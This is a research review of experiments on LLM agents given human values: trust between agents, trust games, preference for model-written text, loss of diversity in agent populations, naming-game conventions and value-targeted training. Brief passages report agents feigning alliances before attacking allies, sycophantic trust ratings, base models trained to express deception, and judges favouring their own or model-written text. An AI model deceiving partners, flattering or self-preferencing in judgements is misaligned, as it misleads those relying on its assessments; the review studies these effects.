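The researchers first needed a model that would express an assigned value, so they compared three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, in English and Japanese. The prompts described a person who considers one of Schwartz's ten values, or one of his four groups of values, extremely important. Some prompts addressed the model as "you", while others presented what followed as such a person's answers. They also varied whether the prompt defined the value and whether the prompt was a system prompt or part of the user's message.

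Each model then answered the 40 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, up to 50 times per prompt. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the control score is

C = (average answer on items about the assigned value) − (average answer on all other items)

Each model has 16 possible scores in each language, one for each combination of eight prompt formats and two sets of values. A model that averages 0.9 on the benevolence items and 0.2 on the rest scores 0.7. If a model failed to give valid answers to at least 10% of the items in the first round, the researchers stopped and recorded no score. They interpreted these gaps as refusals.

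| Model | Scores obtained, English | Scores obtained, Japanese | Best score for single values, English | Best score for single values, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Claude | 3 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that models refused more in Japanese because they had learned to avoid blunt statements from Japanese text. This could explain GPT-4o's gaps between the two languages, but Claude refused almost as often in English, and Gemini failed on the same formats in both languages. Refusals therefore depended at least as much on the model and the wording as on the language.

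Gemini had the highest scores, so it ran all the agents in the main experiment. However, the control score treats universalism as no closer to benevolence than power is, so a model loses points if raising its benevolence also raises its universalism, as Schwartz's circle predicts. The agents were therefore probably more focused on a single value than most people are, which may have made the differences between them unusually easy to notice.

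### Agents trusted partners with similar values

In the main experiment, two agents took five turns each to discuss either their hobbies or what to prioritise in a home they would share, such as price or location. The researchers tested every pairing of the ten values, including each with itself, and repeated each conversation ten times. Each agent then read the conversation and rated from 1 to 5 how much it could trust its partner, rely on it and entrust things to it. The table shows the average trust scores.

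| Values of the two agents | Housing, English | Housing, Japanese | Hobbies, English | Hobbies, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.52 | 4.15 | 3.70 | 3.87 |
| Different, but in the same group | 3.97 | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.74 |
| Neither similar nor opposed | 2.90 | 3.62 | 2.27 | 3.23 |
| In opposed groups | 2.06 | 3.43 | 1.70 | 3.39 |

Trust fell steadily with the distance between agents' values in three of the four columns. In the Japanese conversations about hobbies, agents with opposed values trusted each other slightly more than agents in the row above.

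In the housing task, the gap in ratings between identical and opposed values was 2.45 points in English but 0.73 in Japanese. Sakamoto and colleagues relate the higher and more uniform Japanese ratings to a culture that emphasises harmony. Weaker value prompts in Japanese may also have contributed, because agents that express their values less clearly have less to disagree about. Gemini followed the Japanese prompts better when they named a whole group of values, and the Japanese gap then doubled to 1.46 points. It was still smaller than the English gap of 2.22, so weak prompts probably do not explain the whole difference.

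Agents also rated closeness by choosing one of seven drawings of two circles that overlap to different degrees. In the English conversations about hobbies, closeness fell from 5.85 for identical values to 2.31 for opposed ones. In the Japanese housing task, it fell only from 6.01 to 5.81. Sakamoto and colleagues also checked whether agents with single values produced the same pattern of closeness as agents with whole groups of values. The correlation was about 0.8 in both English tasks but only 0.30 in the Japanese task, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Nearly all the Japanese agents chose a drawing close to the sixth, so there was little variation for values to explain.

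Agents tended to trust each other more if they valued universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity or security. Agents devoted to personal success, pleasure or novelty had more difficulty building trust, especially with partners whose values differed from their own. A hedonistic agent gave a conformist one the lowest possible trust score, while a traditional agent gave a conformist one the highest.

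Similarity itself seems to have affected trust, since the popularity of some values can't easily explain the main result. Each opposed pair combines one of the five trusted values with one of the other five, and the identical pairs cover all ten, so both rows of the table contain about the same mix of popular and unpopular values.

### A judgement or a familiar pattern?

The agents may have judged one another from the conversation, or they may have reproduced a pattern from human writing, in which people often like those who resemble them. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the second explanation. In the study, 77 models completed sentences such as "We are…". The completions from nearly all the base models, which have had no post-training, and from some of the post-trained models favoured their own group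 and disparaged others. Models can therefore produce text that favours people like "us" without assessing a partner.

Agents usually rated their trust in each other higher after discussing housing than after discussing hobbies. But this doesn't settle the question, because a model could also have learned that people who plan a home together trust each other. To separate the explanations, researchers could show an agent a description of its partner's values with no conversation. If the ratings stayed the same, the conversation would have added little. Researchers could also write conversations in which a partner with the same values breaks a promise, and see whether trust falls.

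Sakamoto and colleagues measured whether trust follows similarity but not whether the trusted agent was reliable, which is the most important limit of their study. No partner had a task at which it could succeed or fail, so we can't tell whether a trust score of 4.52 was too high or too low. An agent may have good reason to trust a partner with similar priorities to choose a home, because that partner is more likely to choose one the agent would like, but this reason doesn't apply to adding up a budget. The values an agent professes can also mislead. In CIVA, residents who had been told to reject benevolence spoke of alliances before attacking their allies.

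### Ratings of trust may not predict actions

An agent that rates its partner highly may not rely on it in practice. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) compared three measures of trust between two copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. They first built trust through friendly conversation, a prewritten script or a system prompt that described a trusting relationship. The agents then answered a psychological questionnaire about their partner, decided how much money to invest with it, and responded to its attempts to persuade them.

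All of these methods made agents easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. But methods that raised one measure of trust often had little effect on another or lowered it. For example, combining friendly conversation with a trusting system prompt was the most effective way to increase persuasion but the least effective for increasing investment. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire answers were partly sycophantic, since an agent that has just had a pleasant chat is likely to describe its partner favourably.

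A model can also describe how values or personality affect trust without acting accordingly. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models how various traits would affect the amount of money a person entrusts to a stranger, then had the models play people with those traits. The models' behaviour matched the predicted order perfectly for openness to experience, but correlated negatively with it in every test for level of education. The ratings collected by Sakamoto and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about what the same agents would do with money or a colleague's work.

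### Trust games

Economists measure trust through actions, usually with the trust game. One player, the trustor, receives $10 and can send any part of it to another, the trustee. The trustee receives three times the amount sent and decides how much to return. Sending more puts more of the trustor's money at risk, so the amount sent is used as a measure of trust.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had models from 2023 and earlier play this game, each as 53 personas. Human players sent $5.97 on average. Most GPT-4 personas sent more, and most personas of one GPT-3.5 version sent less. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's trust closely resembled human trust.

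One comparison by Xie and colleagues makes GPT-4's resemblance to people less convincing. In a version of the game where the trustee can't return anything, sending money is generous but involves no trust. People sent $3.6 in that version and $6.0 in the ordinary game, so the prospect of a return added $2.4. GPT-4 sent $6.3 and $6.9, a difference of $0.6. Most of what looked like trust in GPT-4 may therefore have been generosity. Xie and colleagues also used the models' written reasoning to show that the amounts were not random, but *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) cites research in which such reasoning did not faithfully explain the final decision.

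Later studies disagree about how trusting models are. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that people and three models without personas did not differ in the share they sent in a single game, although the models returned more (23% to 32%, compared with 17%). *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models. Low trust isn't necessarily a fault, because sending nothing is the standard game-theoretic solution for selfish players who meet once. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) points out that more trust does not necessarily lead to better outcomes. Whether a trustor sends too much or too little depends on what the trustee will return, and a trustor who meets a stranger has no record to judge this by.

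### Do models prefer the work of other models?

Most models in the study by Xie and colleagues sent more money when told that the trustee was human than when told that it was an LLM agent. Without such labels, the preference can go the other way. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. When GPT-4 had written the second description, the models chose it more often than people did:

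| Item | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, so the exact gaps are uncertain. With text by GPT-3.5, the gap for films disappeared.

These results could mean that each model favours its own writing or that models share a taste for model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to find out which. He compared how often the five models chose their own text with how often they chose text by the other models, adjusting for how attractive each model's text was and how strongly each model favoured model-written text. The advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Models may slightly prefer their own text, but the shared taste is much larger.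 Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he acknowledges that the question bears on his business.

Research on hiring suggests that models have a stronger preference for their own text. An earlier version of the abstract of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that models preferred their own résumés to those written by people or other models. It puts the bias against human-written résumés at 68% to 88%. According to Żatuchin's review of other work, LLM judges' preference for their own output is real but small, varies between models and comes largely from style. In one comparison of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers.

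A preference for certain prose could affect a team in ways similar to trust. A reviewer agent might approve a draft because of its style and miss an error in the figures. If different models share this preference, running the reviewer on another backbone model would not remove the problem.

### Do agents learn whom to rely on?

Researchers studying miscalibrated trust need to control how reliable an agent's partners are. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used an escape game with four agents, each of which knew the answer to one of four puzzles. An agent could pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle, or it could propose the full password. A wrong password killed the agent that proposed it, but if no agent proposed a password, the game eliminated one at random. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong.

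Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked its teammates than it did without memory of earlier games. With a partner that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed (6.2 to 5.7). After failures, some models mainly checked the agent that had failed, while others checked the whole team more. Two failures close together usually caused longer-lasting suspicion than two far apart. Too little trust also hurt performance. The model that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario with failures, mostly because it failed to commit to a password.

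*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) calculated the best action at every step of 324 scenarios. It measured error as regret, the expected cost of the chosen action minus that of the best one. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test of a partner that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, so buying it produced a regret of about 0.25.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Sonnet tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. These models responded to evidence about their partners but often paid for more protection than the evidence justified.

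Recognising a reliable partner seems to be the easier part of trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models could use past interactions to identify the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions, although small models did much worse on a harder set.

### An experiment on values and reliability

Chen varied a partner's reliability but not its values, and Sakamoto and colleagues did the reverse. An experiment that varied both independently could measure how much shared values distort trust.

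An agent with an assigned value would receive budget calculations from a scripted partner. The partner would express either the same value or an opposed one, and would be right either 95% or 60% of the time. The agent would see a record of the partner's past answers, which would be the same whichever value the partner expressed. It would then decide whether to accept each new answer or pay to check it.

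If a check always finds an error, the agent should check when

(1 − r) × L > k

where r is the partner's reliability, L is the cost of accepting an error and k is the cost of a check. Suppose an error costs 10 units and a check costs 2. Accepting an answer from the 95% partner has an expected cost of 0.5, so the agent should accept. With the 60% partner the expected cost is 4, so it should check. The partner's values don't affect either decision.

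The distortion is the difference between how often the agent accepts unchecked answers from partners who share its values and from equally reliable partners with opposed values. If it accepts 50% of the unreliable partner's answers unchecked when their values match and 20% when they conflict, the distortion is 30 percentage points. The agent loses 2 units more by accepting an answer from this partner unchecked than by checking it, so sharing values increases its average loss by 0.6 units per answer. With the reliable partner, the same bias would appear as unnecessary checks when their values conflict.

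The experiment would need partners with no assigned value as a baseline, and an independent check that the values come across in conversation. The partner's writing style should also stay the same, so that a preference for the style isn't mistaken for trust based on values. Lengthening the partner's record from five answers to 50 would show whether the distortion fades as evidence accumulates. If it does, shared values would matter mainly in new teams. The agents could also answer the trust questions that Sakamoto and colleagues used, to test whether a high rating predicts fewer checks.

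## Do groups of agents become too alike?

If agents trust partners who share their values, a like-minded team may work together smoothly. But fewer of its members would notice a shared mistake, and a simulated town of like-minded residents can't show how a varied population would behave. This loss of variety, or homogenisation, has several possible causes, and each needs a separate test.

Agents may be alike because they share one backbone model. To measure this similarity, researchers can give the agents different personas, have each agent answer questions alone, and compare the spread of their answers with the spread among the people the personas represent.

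Different models may also resemble one another, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Researchers can test this by asking several models the same question many times and checking whether answers from different models differ more than answers from the same model. If they don't, running a team on several models adds no variety.

Agents may also become more alike by talking to each other. To test this, researchers can measure how much the agents' answers differ from one another before and after they interact, and do the same for a control group that answers twice without hearing from anyone. Models vary their answers by chance, so without the control group it would be hard to tell how much of a change came from the interaction.

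### Why the average isn't enough

Suppose five residents of a town rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10. The table shows the town at the start and two ways it could develop.

| Town | Ratings | Average rating | Average distance between two residents | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| After residents compromise | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
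| After residents take sides | 1, 1, 5, 9, 9 | 5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The effective number of positions is

n = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

where each p is the share of residents who hold a position. If n is 3, the town is as varied as one with three equally common positions.

The average stays the same in both cases, so measuring it alone would miss both changes. Compromise reduces the typical distance between residents' positions to a fifth of what it was. Taking sides increases that distance but leaves fewer positions, so measuring only distance would suggest that the divided town had become more varied.

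### One model playing five countries

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested how varied agents are when one backbone model plays people from different countries. They prompted five agents to answer as a typical person from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria or New Zealand, and gave each agent 223 questions from the World Values Survey. The distance between two agents is

D = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …) / √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …)

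Here x and y are the two agents' answers to a question, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two answers to it. The group's diversity score is this value averaged over all pairs of agents and multiplied by 100, so five identical agents would score 0.

The most common human answers in the five countries gave a score of 44.1, which none of the 18 backbone models reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.4, GPT-5.4 scored 25.1 and Qwen2.5-32B was lowest with 20.4. Newer models weren't generally more varied. For example, the older GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4.

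The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. Random variation alone produced scores between 7.0 and 15.2, so the models' real diversity is probably lower than the figures suggest. But the human score may be too high, because it is based on each country's most common answer. If 51% of Brazilians chose one end of a scale and 49% chose the other, and Mexicans split the opposite way, the two countries would have nearly the same opinions, yet their most common answers would be as far apart as possible.

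Choosing other countries helped little. Xu and colleagues tested three recent models with all 11,628 possible sets of five countries from a list of 19, and the highest scores were between 29.2 and 35.5. The gap between agents and people also widened as the number of countries increased.

Diversity had almost no correlation (r = −0.12) with alignment, which is how close each agent's answers were to those of its own country. Grok 3's agents, for example, gave answers that were fairly close to their countries' but also close to one another's. This can happen because moderate answers are never very far from anyone's. Checking each agent separately can therefore miss homogenisation in the group.

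Sharing a model can also lead agents to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same model. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With ten agents and a correlation r of 0.68, the effective number of independent agents, n, is about 1.4. In the experiment, a market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the nine extra agents didn't help much.

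### Do different models give different answers?

A team could run on several models instead, but these may be similar too. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

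Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will exceed that, because they share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70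 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

Some homogeneity remained even with this stricter baseline. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. In 750 answers from newer models, 80.5% used the river. One metaphor did dominate, but there were many alternatives, each of them rare, so the description of two clusters was wrong.

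Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers than the models. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from LLMs.

Similar metaphors don't show that models share values. Shared mistakes matter more for a team that checks its own work. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

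Those correlations also need a baseline. If two forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they will make identical errors on every toss, even though neither has a bias. Some of the overlap between models must come from outcomes that nobody could have predicted. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement we should expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the researchers include. Human forecasts of the same 568 events would be a useful comparison.

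### How agents settle on a convention

Agents can also become alike when nothing favours one choice over another. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which pairs of players try to choose the same name for something. In a common version, a speaker says a word it knows. If the listener knows the word too, both forget all their other words. If not, the listener learns it.

 *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) sets out these rules and adapts them to a choice between two words.

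In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents played a similar game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five interactions, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

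All four models nevertheless settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. The four were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models, all now old. In tests with two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its partner repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. A letter that happens to succeed early therefore gets used more, which gives it more chances to succeed.

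Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no measurable preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 picked M first in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even choice. By the third interaction, M's share had risen to 56.3% because of how agents responded to their memories. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing both times, returned to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. As agents met more partners who favoured M, M spread until it became the convention.

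A developer who tested a single agent with an empty memory would find no bias, even though the population would have one. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test for bias in groups as well as in single agents. But their experiment used arbitrary letters, and agents had no reason to resist a change. An agent prompted to value tradition may not give up that value as easily as an arbitrary letter.

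Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that models may have learned about such games from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery's team accepts that such contamination is a problem for this kind of research but denies that it explains their main results. Knowledge of the game could help agents coordinate, but it's less clear why that knowledge would make them prefer M to Q after two failures.

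Fast agreement may also have little to do with interaction. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), five models matched in all of their first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. The agents preferred the name itself, not its position, so they agreed from the start without needing to negotiate. Flint Ashery and colleagues found a similar preference when agents could choose from the whole alphabet. Populations consistently settled on A, even though the list was shuffled each time, because most agents already chose A before they had any memory.

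Chance can also decide the outcome. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that chance has less influence in larger populations and when agents exchange more information. Some populations don't reach agreement. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) calls two words a "mixed-state pair" if a population is still divided between them after 100,000 rounds.

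Conventions also differ in how easily a minority can overturn them. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter, and the share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. The 2026 benchmark yielded threshold estimates for seven of its 12 models, and none fell within the benchmark's human range of 21% to 25%. Such simulations are therefore a poor guide to how large a minority would have to be to overturn a convention in a human society.

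### Communities that write their own rules

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied communities that started with different mixtures of Schwartz's values (*On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*). The communities had 4, 10 or 30 agents, all running on Llama-3.1-70B. In some communities, every agent's values came from a single one of Schwartz's four value groups. Others had a balanced mixture, and control communities had no assigned values. Agents that were assigned values had either one value or two adjacent ones.

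The researchers used stories to give agents values, rather than simply telling them what to value. They wrote 84 ethical dilemmas, and a person labelled the values at stake in each. A model then wrote stories based on these dilemmas, each reflecting one of the labelled values, and a second model removed implausible ones. Each agent read its story and described in its own words what it valued.

For 25 rounds, the agents could invite one another to private conversations on any subject. Each agent then proposed two rules for the community and could comment on the others' proposals. The agents did not vote on the proposals, so these remained suggestions rather than an agreed constitution.

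Agents with one value formed close groups with others who shared it and had few contacts outside them. Agents with two values formed similar groups, but with more links between them. Agents without assigned values formed loose groups and had polite but shallow conversations, while those in the mixed communities discussed subjects such as voting systems and accountability.

In communities without values, nearly 90% of the rules stressed consensus and social harmony, which the researchers associate with Rousseau. In communities with values, 80.3% did, and another 15.7% resembled Locke's emphasis on individual rights and fair procedure. Agents that valued power or security were more likely to propose rules about hierarchy and order, which the researchers associate with Hobbes.

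This shows that value prompts affected the rules, but it isn't good evidence that diversity itself had an effect. The comparison is between agents with and without values, so a community devoted entirely to security might have moved away from Rousseau just as much. Even the mixed communities mostly proposed the same kind of rule. In a community of 30, which writes 60 rules, a fall from 90% to 80% would change only six rules.

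Huang and colleagues also report that balanced communities scored highest on an index of "emergence", followed by those with similar values and then those without values. The index combines depth of conversation, quality of rules and resilience, but the paper gives neither a formula nor the scores. This makes it hard to judge the claim that agents with two values proposed 20% to 30% more high-quality rules.

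The evidence for the paper's other main claims is weaker still. The researchers state in the abstract that diversity made agents' values more stable and that extreme diversity caused instability. They surveyed the agents' values every five rounds but report no survey scores, and they give no results for communities more diverse than the balanced ones, which did best. The levelling-off they report concerns the number of agents, not how varied their values were. Growing from 4 to 10 agents helped more than growing from 10 to 30, and the researchers describe a plateau beyond about 30, although they tested no larger communities. The experiment therefore doesn't identify a point at which more varied values stop helping.

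### When agreement is useful

Some convergence is just successful coordination. The agents in the naming game earn points by choosing the same letter, so the population is no worse off when the other nine possible letters fall out of use. A budget team needs to agree on what "overhead" means before its members can add up the figures.

People may also want agents to agree on basic norms. For example, CIVA's town was stable when every resident was prompted to value benevolence highly. A designer who wanted variety there could vary how much residents value novelty or tradition while still prompting them all to care about their neighbours.

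Simulations don't always reduce variety either. The survey-based simulation by Atif and colleagues lost moderates but gained some rare combinations of values.

Interaction can even add variety. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) reports that agents developed distinct personalities as they talked, and that they invented facts and hashtags, which increased the range of words they used. Varied vocabulary is weak evidence of varied values, but the result shows that conversation doesn't make agents more alike in every respect.

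Only some kinds of variety are useful. A reviewing team needs members that make different mistakes, because a reviewer prone to the same mistakes as the drafter will miss them, even if it has a different personality.

### Do mixed models and mixed values help?

Mixing models increases variety only slightly. Xu and colleagues scored all 1.89 million ways to assign their 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points higher than the best single model, closing about a fifth of the gap to the human score. Even this gain may be overstated, because the best of so many combinations probably benefited from chance variation in the answers. Mixing helped more when a group started with a less varied model. One combination scored 3.2 points higher on diversity than a comparable single model and was also closer to the human answers.

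Interaction may then remove some of the variety. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), mixed populations of models from seven families played the naming game, and the stronger model's convention took over. If values spread in the same way, a team with one strong model and several weaker ones could end up with the strong model's preferences. Nobody has shown this for values, which agents may hold more firmly than names.

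Assigning agents different values or cultures has clearer effects, but there is limited evidence that it improves decisions. Xu and colleagues had groups of five agents vote on 13 public projects, such as health, security or the environment. Each agent chose four projects, and the researchers repeated the vote 20 times. The group with the lowest diversity score concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the group with the highest score spread them more widely. However, the two groups represented different countries, so those countries' priorities, rather than the groups' diversity, may explain the difference. Spreading votes more widely also doesn't necessarily produce a better budget.

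Changing the wording of a request is simpler. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using prompts that requested something original or told the model to avoid the obvious choice. With the strongest prompts, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that the labelling model couldn't classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this rise could easily be chance. The researchers didn't measure whether the metaphors were any good. Originality isn't the aim in a simulated society, because a town made up of unusual people would misrepresent most towns.

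Designers can also limit how much agents influence one another. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in group brainstorming to how agents interact, not to how faithfully they play their personas. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito argue that agents should exchange information but make their own decisions, because a group that keeps some differences can adapt better when conditions change.

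Xu and colleagues measured how much variety agents lose by seeing one another's answers. In each round, an agent saw how the other four had answered a survey question and then answered it again. Every group became less diverse after one round, by an average of 1.27 points, and none returned to its original level in later rounds. The agents' answers also moved slightly closer to those of their own countries. Part of the loss may therefore have been random variation that disappeared when agents had more context. A control group that answered again without seeing the others' answers would help to settle this.

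The gap was already at least eight points for every model before the agents saw one another's answers. The loss was much smaller than that, even if social influence caused all of it. Having agents answer separately can protect the variety a group starts with, but it can't add differences that the backbone model never expressed.

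## What training a chatbot for supportive values changes

A group of agents can only express values that its backbone model can express, and training changes what that model expresses. The developer of a supportive chatbot might train a model for empathy, hoping it will answer hurt people more kindly and otherwise behave as before. To test whether this works, Arora and colleagues trained models for one value at a time, then measured changes in other values, factual knowledge, human-like language and refusals of harmful requests.

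### How a preference pair teaches one value

The training material came from four public collections of preference pairs. A language model, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, listed the values it found in every answer, and the researchers chose 15 of these values. Several, such as empathy, honesty, curiosity and open-mindedness, are qualities people might want in a supportive chatbot. The researchers included deception and violence only to see how they would affect safety.

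Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that she can't come to his wedding. One answer gives her a short script, and the other also acknowledges that she must feel torn. Training for empathy rewards the second answer. If the original labels favour the first, the researchers swap them. They leave out pairs in which both answers are empathetic, or neither is, because the model can't learn from these what empathy adds.

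Swaps were common because the original rater had rejected the empathetic answer in 53% of the 66,509 pairs for empathy. Raters may have had good reasons, such as a mistake in that answer, so this kind of training could reward a value at the expense of quality.

The labels also contain errors. For each value, three people judged each of 100 answers that were supposed to express it. On average, at least one of them recognised the intended value in 77% of the answers, but this ranged from 99% for violence to 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect any chatbot to be empathetic and notice empathy only when a reply shows an unusual amount of it. The low figure could also mean that many of the "empathetic" answers were just polite.

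The researchers trained eight versions of three small open-weight models: OLMo-2 (13 billion parameters), Mistral Nemo (12 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Some were base models, some had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and the "instruct" versions had been through full post-training.

### How often the values appeared

Each model then wrote 6,360 texts about 212 political issues, such as cryptocurrency regulation. The table shows the percentage of texts that expressed the target value, averaged over all 15 values, for five of the eight models. "Prompt" means a system prompt that asked for the value.

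| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo-2 instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

In the instruct models, which are the closest to a finished chatbot, training alone hardly increased the target value, and most of the increase came from the prompt. Arora and colleagues measured human-like language and refusals with the prompt and training combined, so the side effects in these models may come mainly from the prompt.

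With both methods, empathy appeared in 71% of texts, justice in 50%, honesty in 25%, curiosity in 14% and engagement in 2%, averaged over all eight models. The amount of training data doesn't explain these differences, since justice had 3,590 pairs and curiosity had 15,758. The topics may explain some of the differences. An essay on a political issue will often mention justice, but it gives a model little reason to ask a follow-up question.

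The percentages also depend on a training setting that controls how closely a model has to stay to its original behaviour. Loosening it raised honesty from 25% to 59% and fairness from 47% to 82%. The same method was used to label the training data and measure the results, so a model could have learned some of the method's quirks along with the value.

All the models also expressed fewer different values when a prompt asked for one value, whereas training without a prompt left the number close to its original level. Giving each agent in a team a value prompt might therefore make the agents differ more from one another but narrow the range of values each one expresses.

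### Which other values came along

Models trained and prompted for one value often expressed others. Creativity appeared with innovation, honesty with respect and transparency, justice with fairness, and empathy with understanding. Some of these pairs are near-synonyms, and the labelling model could use its own words, so it may have given two names to the same behaviour.

When Arora and colleagues trained models that had already been post-trained to express deception, the models most often expressed transparency, accountability and understanding instead. Training for violence led them to express respect and understanding. The researchers conclude that the earlier safety training took precedence. Base models, which had no such training, expressed deception more often than any other value when trained for it.

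Side effects of this kind don't necessarily follow Schwartz's circle. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 17 values in two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, while either giving the model a role, with a job and a personality type, or amplifying a single feature of its internal activity. A role affected an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while an amplified feature affected about four in each model.

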